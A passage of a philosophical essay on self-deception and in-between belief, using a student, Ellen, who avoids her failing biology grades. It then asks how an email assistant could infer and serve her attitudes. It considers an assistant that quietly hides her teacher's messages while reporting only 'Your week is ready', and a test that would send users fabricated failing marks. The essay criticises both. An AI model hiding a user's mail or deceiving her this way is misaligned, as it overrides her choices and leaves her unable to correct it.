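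When her friend asks about biology, Ellen may likewise consider the question, judge that she is doing well and truthfully say so. She is not lying, even though she still dreads the email. Some philosophers hold that people can sincerely assert only what they believe, and Schwitzgebel has to reject this. He suggests that sincerity may require only a judgment, or only some of the dispositions that belief requires, but he does not choose between the two.

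Audi also thought that Ann could sincerely say she would recover without believing it, but he added that she unconsciously knew she was dying. Schwitzgebel explains such sincere statements without assuming any unconscious knowledge. He also judges Ellen's self-knowledge less harshly than Funkhouser did in 2005, because he thinks she would be partly right if she said, "I believe I'm doing well."

Another of his characters, Juliet, shows that people can have this gap between judgment and belief without deceiving themselves. She is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them says something insightful than when other students do. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change, whereas Ellen could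 not acknowledge her dread and go on as before.

### Whether suspicion is enough

Funkhouser came to a similar view in 2009. Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, quotes his claim that our failure to describe the self-deceived precisely comes from "a real indeterminacy" and not from our limited knowledge of them. Porcher agrees, and argues for this conclusion by trying to show that Mele's alternative fails. Mele says that a conflicted self-deceiver believes p but also thinks there is a significant chance that not-p, or suspects that not-p. Porcher goes through the things that this extra attitude could be:

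1. It could be a special attitude, weaker than belief. Mele would then have to say what suspicion is and how it can sometimes override a belief. His theory would be no simpler than those that rely on avowal or pretense.
2. It could be a second belief, that not-p, which the person holds with less confidence. This brings back the static paradox.
3. It could mean only that her confidence in p varies between 0.5 and 1. Porcher thinks this cannot explain Dr. Androvna, who has never been much of a correspondent but now writes effusive letters to distant friends and relatives, hinting at farewells and urging them to visit soon. At such times she seems to think it more likely that she has cancer than that she is well.
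4. It could mean that her confidence varies between 0 and 1. We would then say that she believes p whenever she acts as if p, and not-p whenever she acts as if not-p. Porcher thinks that a belief of this kind would explain and predict nothing.

He concludes that we should stop worrying about what self-deceivers really believe and describe their dispositions in as much detail as we can.

His argument against the third possibility is weak, because Dr. Androvna's letters, like her will, take little effort to write and make sense even if she thinks she is probably well. The fourth possibility is not hopeless either, because a belief that varies can help us predict what someone will do if we know what makes it vary.

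Porcher is more convincing when he argues that a wish cannot direct avoidance on its own. He would like a journal to accept his article, but he would not avoid signs of a rejection unless he also had some information, in whatever form, that a rejection was possible. Ellen must similarly have registered that her grades may be bad, or she would have no reason to run from her teacher in particular. But she could have registered this by suspecting it, as Mele says.

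In 2013 Sophie Archer objected that hope, suspicion and anxiety can explain such behavior without any indeterminacy. We could say that Ellen hopes she is doing well, suspects that she isn't, and is anxious about finding out. The hope would explain her cheerful talk, the suspicion her choice of what to avoid, and the anxiety the pit in her stomach. These are ordinary attitudes, and she could determinately have all three. Someone who describes Ellen this way might still agree with Schwitzgebel that she believes neither p nor not-p, and disagree only about whether her state is indeterminate.

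This works well for the last four rows of the table and less well for the first four. People who only hope that they are doing well usually say so and do not claim to know that they missed nothing. Ellen's feeling of confidence on her walk also goes beyond hope. Schwitzgebel could add that suspicion has a stereotype too, which includes being ready to admit the suspicion to oneself, and that Ellen only partly matches it. If so, calling her suspicious does not remove the indeterminacy. Still, we learn more about what Ellen will do next from "she suspects it" than from "she is in between", and Schwitzgebel's longer description of her would have to include everything that "suspects" conveys.

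### Degrees of confidence

Many people would say that belief comes in degrees and that Ellen is somewhere in the middle. Lynch revises Mele's conditions along these lines, so that a self-deceiver need not believe p outright, as long as her biased handling of the evidence leaves her noticeably more convinced of p than the evidence warrants. He also drops Mele's requirement that p be false, partly because the coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment might have been right to doubt the article, whose evidence the experimenters had made up.

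Lynch's conditions apply to people who have no settled belief. Suppose that impartial readers of the evidence would rate their conviction that not-p at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the self-deceiver rates hers at 5. She does not believe p, but her desire has made her much less convinced that not-p than they would be. Lynch does not think the numbers are always exact. There may be no fact about whether a football fan's confidence in his team is 0.7 or 0.8, although 0.8 is clearly closer than 0.2.

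A person at 5 is uncertain, which is different from being divided as Geraldine is. Schwitzgebel accepts that low confidence is one way of being in between. He says that if Joe were only fairly confident about the beer, Joe would offer to check before promising the guest one, and would be less surprised to find none. Geraldine is quite sure at lunch that Adam doesn't smoke and quite sure at two in the morning that he does, which is different from being 60 percent confident that he doesn't.

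Bets make the difference clear. Suppose that Ellen cares only about the money, and that c is her confidence that she is passing. She should risk L dollars to win W dollars if

c × W > (1 − c) × L

If c is 0.6, she should risk $10 to win $20 but refuse to risk $20 to win $10, because the second bet requires a confidence above two thirds. We would also expect her to say "I think I'm passing" and to check her marks before signing up for an advanced course. A single number describes all of this behavior well.

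Suppose that over lunch with friends she would risk $20 to win $10, which requires a confidence above two thirds. But when the teacher's email has just arrived, she would refuse to risk $10 to win $20, which makes sense only if her confidence is below one third. No single number fits both bets, so we need at least two, one for each situation.

Darrell Rowbottom proposed something like this in 2007, suggesting that in-between believing might just be a degree of belief that is very sensitive to context. In 2019 he and Chan applied the idea of shifting degrees of belief to self-deception. On this approach, Ellen is confident at lunch and loses that confidence when the email arrives, so she never holds two opposed beliefs at once.

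One of Schwitzgebel's two objections to Rowbottom's proposal is that it leaves out a person's general attitude. When Juliet is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor students, she still has some attitude toward racial equality. A defender of shifting degrees of confidence could reply that her general attitude is just the list of those degrees in different situations. That seems reasonable, but such a list is close to Schwitzgebel's description of her dispositions.

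His other objection is harder to answer. Juliet can show both attitudes at once, for example when she grades a Black student's essay on racial equality and undervalues it while agreeing with its conclusion. Ellen might also tell a friend with complete conviction that she is doing well while steering them both away from the teacher's office. A high number would fit what she is saying and a low one would fit where she is walking, though she does both in the same situation. We could give her a separate number for each kind of response, but that would take us back to the table.

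Lynch has his own reason to doubt that cases like Ellen's are indeterminate. He suspects that philosophers reach this verdict by giving words and conduct equal weight as evidence, although people usually risk nothing by what they say. Schwitzgebel does not need to weigh them equally, since he allows some dispositions to be more central than others. And Ellen takes a real risk by signing up for advanced biology if she is failing the introductory course. By Lynch's test, this is evidence that she has some confidence in p, though a student who thought she was only probably passing might take the same risk.

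### Stored beliefs

On Schwitzgebel's account, Ellen would dodge her teacher and dread the email, but the account doesn't explain what causes her to. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this is a serious fault in *Against dispositionalism* (2017), where they defend representationalism, the view that to believe p is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation whose content is p. On their version, the mind literally stores these representations and retrieves them to guide speech and action.

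Schwitzgebel had argued that the view of beliefs as stored representations cannot easily deal with in-between cases, because the mind either has a representation or lacks it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the mind may store its beliefs in separate fragments, and that different processes may draw on different fragments. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who once held three beliefs without putting them together: that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a railroad ran east to west, and that the two were parallel.

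Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain Geraldine in the same way. She has stored both the belief that Adam smokes marijuana and the belief that he doesn't, and she uses them at different times. Ellen's speech and planning could draw on a belief that she is doing well, while her quicker reactions draw on a belief that she isn't. This account brings back the dual-belief requirement and divides the mind much as Davidson's does, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want evidence from psychology to show where the divisions are.

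Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use card-sorting experiments to illustrate their complaint that dispositions only describe what representations explain. People are faster and make fewer mistakes when picking out the spades and clubs than when picking out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. They say the second task is harder because the sorter's belief about it contains negations, which take extra work. A dispositionalist can report that people with the belief containing negations tend to sort more slowly, but cannot use the belief's structure to explain why.

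They make a similar point about causes. A glass does not break from fragility alone, because something has to hit it. Likewise, they argue, a disposition cannot make anyone act until a mental event triggers it, and the best candidate for that event is the activation of a stored representation.

They also think that many cases are puzzling only because they lack detail, which experiments could supply. Inferring something should take longer than retrieving it from memory. People who have stored the belief that there are eight planets should therefore confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127. In principle, Ellen's reaction times could help to show whether she has stored the belief that she is failing or infers the danger each time. But researchers would have to compare many reaction times, because retrieving a stored belief can also be slow.

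In a later reply, written for psychologists after a 2021 conference, Schwitzgebel agreed that a deep explanation is a virtue when we have one, but denied that we have one here. He sees no good evidence that believing p always, or even typically, involves having an internal representation of p. He compares the claim that it must to insisting that every extravert has a switch in the head set to "E", because otherwise we could not explain why extraverts go to parties. Something inside them does explain it, but it need not be that simple. He allows that people may have representations of what they believe, even contradictory ones, but says we should not define belief by them.

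If Ellen did have two contradictory representations, the disagreement would be partly about which states to call beliefs. Schwitzgebel argued in the earlier paper that a representation must be well integrated with the rest of the mind to count as a belief, since the early stages of vision represent things that nobody believes. So if each of Ellen's representations guided only some of her responses, she would be in between believing and not believing. But no experiment on hidden belief has established that self-deceivers have such a pair of representations.

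Representationalists are right that Schwitzgebel's table does not explain why Ellen's avoidance, dread and lack of surprise go together. A stored belief that she is failing would explain this, but so would a mere suspicion.

### How saying it can help to make it so

Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, argues that belief ascriptions help to shape the attitudes they describe, and that this is a reason to accept in-between cases of belief.

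Tumulty first objects to the assumption that anyone who falls short of believing p must be in some other definite state that gets in the way. In her example, Frances knows that her friend Harry's birthday is on April 13 and that he cares about it, but she is overwhelmed with work and does nothing on the day. If we insist that Frances does not believe Harry's birthday is in April, we make her too much like a new colleague who has never wondered about it. If we insist that she does, we need another state to explain why she did nothing, such as a judgment that Harry is unimportant, but then she would not simply have forgotten. Tumulty compares Frances to someone who sings "Tea for Two" badly, which a person can do without singing some other song well.

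Ellen may likewise not fully believe that she is doing well, yet not believe that she is doing badly either. But anything from a cake in a bakery window to a passing remark could remind Frances of the birthday, whereas Ellen avoids reminders. It is hard to see what could explain this avoidance other than a fear or suspicion about her grades.

Tumulty then distinguishes several things people do when they ascribe an attitude. Sometimes they describe someone, and sometimes they use a convenient shorthand, as when one student warns another that Juliet thinks white students are smarter. They may also be trying to change a person, as when a friend says "You really want to quit smoking" to a man searching a bag for cigarettes. This ascription would probably be false if every ascription had to be true or false. But if the man is in between, it can be appropriate, and hearing it may help him want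 to quit. Juliet can also commit herself to believing in equality by saying that she does, and a friend can tell her that she does not, hoping she will work to prove him wrong.

One danger is that people will take such encouragement as a compliment. Juliet, told that she believes in equality, may stop trying. Schwitzgebel has the same worry about views that equate belief with sincere judgment, because they let us feel free of prejudice as soon as we reach the right opinion. Tumulty replies that people who know others rely on a description of them are motivated to act in line with it.

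This motive would not help Ellen. Juliet improves by bringing her reactions into line with her avowal because it is true, but Ellen's avowal is false. If people told Ellen that she believes she is doing well and she tried to live up to that, she might lose her dread and open the teacher's emails calmly, but she would have to explain away their contents. She would then match the stereotype in every row and be more deceived than before. A friend who said "You know there's something wrong in biology" would be overstating what Ellen now believes, but if she lived up to that description, she would read her marks.

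## What an assistant can infer from conflicting words and conduct, 2016 to the present

Suppose Ellen uses an AI assistant that sorts her email and keeps her calendar. It has much the same evidence as her friends. It can read what she writes to them about biology, and it keeps a record of the messages she leaves unopened. Economists and computer scientists have developed methods for inferring what people want from records like these.

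### Inferring desires from choices

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two research traditions in its title, the first from economics and the second from computer science. Both assume that a person has a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much she values it, and that she tries to get as much reward as she can, given her beliefs about what her actions will lead to. The researcher observes her actions and works backward to the reward function. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

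Nobody always picks the best option, so these methods usually treat people as nearly rational. They assume the chance that a person chooses an option with value V is proportional to e^(α × V), where α measures how reliably she picks better options. If α is 0, she chooses at random.

We can apply this rule to Ellen with invented numbers. Suppose α is 1 and opening a message from her teacher takes 1 unit of effort. What she learns from it is worth 4 units if she cares about her grades and nothing if she doesn't. A student who cares will open each message with probability e^3 ÷ (e^3 + 1), or 95 percent, and an indifferent student with probability 27 percent. The chance of leaving three messages unopened is about 39 percent for the indifferent student and 0.01 percent for the one who cares. A program that uses this rule will infer that Ellen is indifferent to her grades, and it may start filing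 her teacher's emails with the advertisements.

The program goes wrong because effort is the only deterrent it accounts for. Ellen could find an email hard to open because she cares what is in it and dreads finding out.

Assuming that the program knows what the person believes leads to a different mistake. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. She wrongly thinks that if the robot leaves the map on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers that it go left. An observer who assumes she knows the map will infer that she values something on the left. Similarly, if Ellen signs up for advanced biology, an assistant that has seen her marks and assumes she knows them too may infer that she doesn't mind failing.

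Marklund and Van Roy suggest a model in which a person judges a route by the rewards along it plus her own estimate of what will happen afterward. Since her estimate can be wrong, a false belief can explain her choice. An assistant could then conclude that Ellen wants to pass and wrongly expects to. But that would be an honest mistake, and someone who has made an honest mistake has no reason to protect her estimate from her teacher.

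### Allowing for ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015; in print 2016) allows for false beliefs and for choices that are inconsistent over time. It mentions a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program might predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

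Psychologists use hyperbolic discounting to model how someone's preferences change over time. The model divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay. With the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110 ÷ 2, or $55, so he prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so he prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

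Evans and colleagues tried the model on stories about a character choosing where to eat. In one, he heads for a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut store on the way, perhaps because he gave in to temptation. In another, he reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store. He may have foreseen the temptation, or he may have been walking to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses that could explain his route.

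When the character chose the donut store twice and the cafe once, by the longer route, the program calculated a 59 percent probability that he preferred the cafe. A program that ignored temptation would have inferred he preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent thought he preferred the cafe, which is hard to distinguish from an even split given the 7-point margin of error.

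The character who takes the long way round resembles Ellen, except that he avoids what he might do and she avoids what she might learn. In this model, beliefs change only in response to evidence. Before it sees any choices, the program also treats preferences and beliefs as independent, so a character who longs for noodles is no more likely to think that the noodle shop is open. To describe motivated belief, a program would need at least four additions:

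1. The person must gain something from a belief, or from escaping distress. Otherwise leaving an email unopened could only save effort. Oster and colleagues' model of people at risk of Huntington's disease includes a gain of this kind.
2. Her wishes must be able to affect how she interprets evidence.
3. She must have some information that the evidence may be unwelcome, as Porcher argued.
4. What she says must be able to differ from the belief that guides her other actions.

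*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula close to the second addition. In it, a person perceives a worse-than-expected result as better than it was. If Ellen expected a mark of 80 and got 40, a bias of strength 0.5 would lead her, on average, to treat the mark as at least 40 + 0.5 × (80 − 40), or 60. The bias in this formula depends on what she expects, and would have to depend on what she wants instead.

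Each addition also gives the program more to infer. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a model in which emotions influence people's goals and beliefs. To infer an emotion, an observer must know or infer the person's beliefs and goals at two or more steps.

### Three hypotheses about Ellen

An assistant does not need a complete model of Ellen to reason about her in this way. Suppose that it considers three hypotheses:

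- She believes that she is passing.
- She knows that she is failing and avoids reminders because they distress her.
- She suspects that she is failing and wants to believe otherwise.

The table gives invented probabilities for each hypothesis, and for what Ellen would do if it were true. After each new observation, the assistant applies Bayes's rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of that observation if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

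| | Believes she is passing | Knows she is failing | Suspects, and wants to believe otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that she would say she is doing well | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| **Probability after she says it** | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Chance that she would leave the email unopened | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| **Probability after she leaves it** | 28% | 16% | 56% |
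| Chance that she would pay the deposit | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| **Probability after she pays it** | 49% | 2% | 49% |

First, Ellen says that she is doing well. The assistant multiplies 0.70 by 0.80 to get 0.56 for the first hypothesis, and gets 0.04 and 0.16 for the other two. Dividing each by their sum, 0.76, gives 74, 5 and 21 percent. Her statement makes it less likely that she knows she is failing, but it does not help the assistant tell the first hypothesis from the third, because a student who wants to believe that she is passing is as likely to say so as one who does believe it.

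Then Ellen leaves the email about her performance unopened, and the third hypothesis becomes the most likely. This depends heavily on assuming that a confident student would ignore such an email only 10 percent of the time. If Ellen ignores 40 percent of emails from all her teachers, the assistant should use that figure instead, and the chance that she believes she is passing would be 61 percent rather than 28 percent. The assistant can check this by looking at how often she ignores messages from her history teacher.

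Ellen's last choice is whether to pay a $200 deposit for advanced biology, which she will lose if she fails her current course. A student who knows she is failing has little reason to pay. One who only suspects it might pay because backing out would feel like an admission. Ellen's payment therefore raises the third hypothesis from 3.5 to 21 times as likely as the second. But a confident student would be even more willing to pay, so the first hypothesis becomes about as likely as the third. If Ellen had declined, the three hypotheses would have had probabilities of 17, 23 and 60 percent.

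The assistant could offer to read Ellen's marks aloud to help separate the first hypothesis from the third. A confident student would probably say yes. If Ellen refused, the assistant should not treat the refusal as entirely independent evidence, because whatever made her ignore the email probably made her refuse as well. If she is in between believing and not believing, none of the three hypotheses describes her, and the probabilities may keep shifting from one situation to the next.

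### Watching and testing

The deposit is informative because it gives Ellen a choice she would not otherwise have faced. Biechy and colleagues proved that without such interventions, an observer may learn nothing about whether a person is biased. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options and has to learn how likely each is to succeed. If one option succeeds 40 percent of the time but she mistakes half its failures for successes, it will seem to her to succeed 70 percent of the time, and she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often. An observer that sees only her choices can do no better than guess whether she is biased, however long it watches.

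In their simulations, an observer who could also see the results gradually learned which kind of user it was watching. Similarly, an assistant with access to Ellen's marks would be better able to judge this than one that saw only her email habits, because it could compare her confidence with her results.

An observer can also detect a bias that grows stronger with a person's confidence by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two kinds of user almost completely. Biechy and colleagues think this would be far too disruptive in practice, and they say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They have not tested the method on people. In Ellen's case, it would mean sending her a series of fake failing marks to see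 whether she explained them away, whereas the deposit involves no deception.

### Why behavior cannot separate desires from errors

The percentages in the table depend on assumptions about how a student with certain beliefs and desires would behave. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot derive such assumptions from behavior alone.

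One approach starts with a person's policy, which is a complete description of what she would do in every situation. It treats the policy as the product of her reward function, which represents her desires, and a planner, which turns those desires into actions and includes all her biases and errors. To learn what Ellen desires, an observer has to divide her policy into these two parts.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows Ellen's whole policy, so watching her for longer or offering her new choices would add nothing. They show that her behavior still fits every possible set of desires, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces her policy whatever reward function it receives.

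The natural reply is that a planner like that is absurd and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this does not help:

1. Any explanation that fits Ellen can be used to work out her policy. No such explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
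2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into an empty explanation. One is that Ellen wants nothing in particular and simply behaves this way. Another is that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
3. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. If the sensible one is that Ellen wants to pass and makes some mistakes, the opposite is that she wants to fail and is extremely bad at it.

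A sensible explanation would have to specify when Ellen's biases affect her and by how much, so it is probably longer than the empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, in which only a few extra lines are needed.

The result applies directly to disputes about self-deception. Ellen may want to do well and be making a mistake by leaving the email unopened, or she may want to keep believing that she is doing well and be succeeding. Either desire could lead to the same policy, so we could not tell which she has even from a perfect record of her behavior. Offering her tutoring or a calming pill would separate the two desires only if we assume that she would choose sensibly between the offers.

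Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions". They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. An assistant could use the same assumptions to rule out the idea that Ellen wants to fail. They would help much less in choosing between wanting to pass and wanting to believe that she is passing, because people who have thought hard about self-deception disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgments about rationality vary between cultures, and that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Human judges in Evans and colleagues' study were almost evenly divided even about the simpler case of a man who wanted lunch.

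### Written instructions and past choices

An assistant could avoid some of these problems by asking people what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared asking people with inferring their preferences from their conduct, in an online experiment with 267 people in the United States.

Ellis and Huang had each person choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries on their behalf, and then choose from 13 new pairs. They used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to build two agents for each person, one given the person's first 13 choices and the other given the written instructions. Both agents had to predict the person's later choices. Some of the agents' decisions could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

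| What the agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Past choices had a small but statistically reliable advantage over instructions, and two well-chosen ones predicted as well as the instructions did. When the language model wrote the instructions based on a person's choices, the agent that followed them was right 73 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang infer that people's own instructions were less useful mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. Results varied widely between people, though, with past choices working better for 46 percent and instructions for 28 percent.

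People were poor at judging which group they were in. Ellis and Huang asked each person to pick one of the two agents to make decisions for them. Among people for whom one agent did better than the other, 56 percent picked the better one, which was not significantly better than guessing. Most people chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

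The experiment does not test self-deception, because nothing in it gave people a motive to be wrong about themselves. A person who fails to mention that she dislikes long odds has given incomplete instructions, but she is not avoiding the thought. The lotteries also presented no unwelcome evidence to ignore.

The measure of success would also be misleading in Ellen's case. Ellis and Huang counted an agent as right when it matched what the person went on to choose. An agent that learned from Ellen's past behavior would correctly predict that she will leave the next email unopened, but this would not show that she wants it to stay unopened. Ellis and Huang say that future research could look at cases where people's stated preferences and choices diverge, and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

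In one of their additional tests, agents received both the instructions and the past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, did so 49 percent of the time. So what an assistant infers from the same conflicting evidence about a user like Ellen may depend on which company's model it uses.

### Recognizing denial in conversation

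Some researchers have recently studied whether language models can recognize psychological defenses, including denial, in what people write. Na, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, collected 200 emotional support conversations. Two annotators labeled each of the 2,336 messages from people seeking help, using a scale that clinicians developed to rate defenses. One of its levels, disavowal, covers denial, rationalization, projection and retreat into fantasy, and 124 messages received that label. The annotators' agreement was substantial but far from perfect, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

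Other researchers then competed to build systems that could assign the labels. According to *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026), 21 teams registered final results, and the best system scored 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The score covers the whole range of defenses, so it does not measure how well the systems recognized denial. The systems tended to label too many messages as mature coping, which was also the most common correct label. Such a system might take Ellen's calm assurance that she is on top of biology as a sign of good mental health.

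Even a perfect score would not show that a system could recognize self-deception. One of the examples of disavowal is a person who says he missed a promotion because his boss is biased, not because of his performance. If the boss is biased, the complaint is accurate, but the annotators could not check this because they saw only the conversation up to that message. Na and colleagues also decided against labeling individual defenses such as denial, because transcripts lack evidence about how a person behaves over time and in different situations. An assistant that handles someone's email may have that evidence, but the annotators and the competing systems did not.

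Language models can also have trouble with an avowal itself. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), when a user states a belief that rests on a false claim, models often correct the claim and fail to acknowledge that the user believes it. If Ellen wrote that she believes she is passing, such a model might tell her that she isn't without taking her belief into account, and so lose the first piece of evidence in the table.

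A model's record of a user can be wrong from the start. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports that models attribute characteristics to users that they never revealed, and that the models most capable of building such profiles almost never revise earlier inferences. If such a model had noted that Ellen does not care about her grades, it might keep the note even after she opened the email and asked her teacher for help.

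## Whether an assistant should serve the avowed or the revealed attitude

An assistant that is unsure what Ellen believes still has to decide how to handle her email. Suppose that one Monday she asks it to plan her week and says that biology is going well, so her free evenings can go to history. The assistant sorts her mail and has already read the message she left unopened. In it, her teacher writes that Ellen's average is 48, that she needs 60 to pass the course, and that she can join a tutoring group if she replies by Wednesday.

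The assistant could follow any of four policies:

| Policy | What the assistant does | What it writes to Ellen |
|---|---|---|
| Act on what she says | Leaves the message in the inbox and plans the week around history | "You say biology is going well, so I've given your evenings to history." |
| Act on what her conduct seems to reveal | Moves this message and later ones from the teacher to a folder she rarely opens | "Your week is ready." |
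| Act on an aim that fits both | Adds two biology sessions to her calendar | "I've put in some biology too, since the final exam counts for a lot." |
| Put the conflict to her | Leaves the message where it is and points it out | "You say biology is going well, but your teacher has sent a message that needs an answer by Wednesday. Shall I open it, sum it up or leave it?" |

### Acting on what Ellen says

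The best reason for planning the week as Ellen asked is that it is her week. Borman (2022), in *Self‐deception and moral interests*, points out that we normally treat adults as authorities on the interests they avow, so anyone who accuses a person of deceiving herself about them has to overcome that presumption. It is also hard to know when such an accusation is warranted. Ellen's assistant has only her messages and calendar to go by. She may already have talked to her teacher in the corridor, and students should not have to explain every email they ignore.

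On the philosopher McGeer's "agency model", people have authority over their own minds because they can shape them, not because they can observe them better than anyone else. When Ellen says that she wants to pass, she can make her statement true by joining the tutoring group and doing the work. The assistant cannot do that for her, however closely it has watched her. If her authority came only from observation, the presumption would be weak, because an assistant with a full record of her unopened messages might sometimes be the better observer.

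But Ellen's authority covers only her aims. She can make it true that she wants to pass, but she cannot raise her average by saying that she is doing well. An assistant can therefore defer to her about what she wants and still doubt what she says about biology. Bagnoli, in *Self-Deception and Agential Authority*, goes further, arguing that self-deception protects a person's self by undermining her authority over her mental life. If so, the presumption of authority is weakest when the person really is deceiving herself, but a helper can appeal to this only if they already know that she is.

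Deferring to everything people say about themselves can harm them. MacKenzie, in *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure*, describes Florence Foster Jenkins, a New York socialite who believed she was an accomplished soprano but could not sing in tune. She played the piano well and had no trouble judging other performers. She kept her belief by surrounding herself with flatterers and attributing bad reviews to jealousy, and when she sang at Carnegie Hall, the audience roared with laughter. An assistant that agreed with whatever its user said about her talents would be another flatterer, available at any hour.

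The assistant in the table avoids outright flattery by writing "you say biology is going well", which is true, rather than "I'm glad biology is going well". Its silence can still mislead Ellen, who relies on it to sort her mail and may reasonably infer that nothing in her inbox is urgent. If she had told it never to mention her grades, its silence would not suggest that, but she has only asked for a plan.

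Ellen's avowed attitudes also conflict in practice. She says that she is doing well, and she would presumably say that she wants to pass. But a plan that assumes she is doing well makes her less likely to pass because, as MacKenzie notes, people who deceive themselves about how their studies are going see no reason to study more.

### Acting on what Ellen does

What people do sometimes predicts their choices better than what they say, as Ellis and Huang found with lotteries. MacKenzie gives an example from her own life. She would like to be someone who appreciates art films, and for more than five years she has told herself that she will soon watch *The Last Year at Marienbad*. But after a long day at work, she wants to watch *The Great British Bakeoff*. An assistant that chose what to show her based on what she says about herself would often annoy her. If it offers the baking show instead,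 she has a pleasant evening and loses very little.

Ellen stands to lose more, and her conduct is harder to interpret. MacKenzie separates two parts of valuing something. Endorsing a value means believing the thing is worth valuing and wanting to be someone who values it. Embodying a value means treating it as a reason for action and living by it. A person may do either without the other. MacKenzie endorses the value of art films but does not live by it, while someone who prides himself on his working-class tastes may watch them constantly and be embarrassed about it.

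In MacKenzie's next example, a woman cares a great deal about being a good singer. She might take lessons, or the thought of singing badly might horrify her so much that she avoids any occasion where someone could ask her to sing. Both reactions reveal that she cares about singing, but the second prevents her from living by that value. An observer who saw only that she refused every invitation to sing would conclude that music bored her. An assistant that filed the teacher's messages with the advertisements would make the same mistake about Ellen.

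The assistant can sometimes tell fear from indifference by which messages Ellen avoids. A student who doesn't care about biology will probably ignore most of her teacher's messages. If Ellen promptly opens a message about bringing a lab coat on Thursday but leaves only those about her performance unopened, she is avoiding a particular kind of news, and people seldom avoid news that doesn't matter to them.

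An assistant that hides messages also distorts its own evidence. Suppose it hides mail from anyone whose messages Ellen opens less than a fifth of the time, and she opened 1 of the last 10 from her biology teacher. She opens none of the next 10 because she never sees them. Her record is now 1 in 20, which looks like stronger evidence that she does not care, but half of that record is the result of the assistant hiding her mail.

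Someone might defend the assistant by saying that Ellen's conduct reveals what she really values, which is peace of mind. MacKenzie considers a similar claim about a man who stays in an unhappy relationship and tells himself he stays out of love, while his friends say he really values security. She agrees that he lives by that value but denies that this is the whole truth about him. He hides his preference for security from himself because he wants to be someone who stays only for love. If his friends helped him feel secure, they would be serving the value he lives by at the expense of the one he endorses. Likewise, an assistant that kept Ellen calm by hiding her mail would ignore why the mail upsets her.

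MacKenzie's argument shows that something matters to Ellen, but not exactly what. She may care about biology, her parents' opinion, or being a student who never struggles. An assistant that guesses wrong could help her toward something she does not want. Because the assistant moves the messages without telling her, she has no chance to correct its guess.

### Acting on what both have in common

The assistant can avoid some of these guesses by looking for an aim that fits both Ellen's words and her conduct. Passing the course is the obvious candidate, since she would say she wants to pass, and a student who wanted to pass might well dread a message about her performance. The assistant adds two biology sessions to her week without having to decide whether she believes she is doing well. The sessions take a confident student a couple of hours and may help a failing one a great deal. Adding them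 does not accuse her of anything, and she can delete them if she does not want them.

Some of the agreement may come from the assistant's own assumptions. Ellen's conduct is equally consistent with a wish to pass and a wish to keep believing that she is passing, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. The assistant can partly resolve this by asking her whether she wants to pass. Her answer establishes what she avows, but not which wish keeps her from opening the message.

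The plan also leaves Ellen without information that she needs. Suppose that the final exam counts for 40 percent of the course and that her average of 48 covers the other 60 percent. To reach 60 overall, she needs a mark x on the exam such that

0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × x = 60

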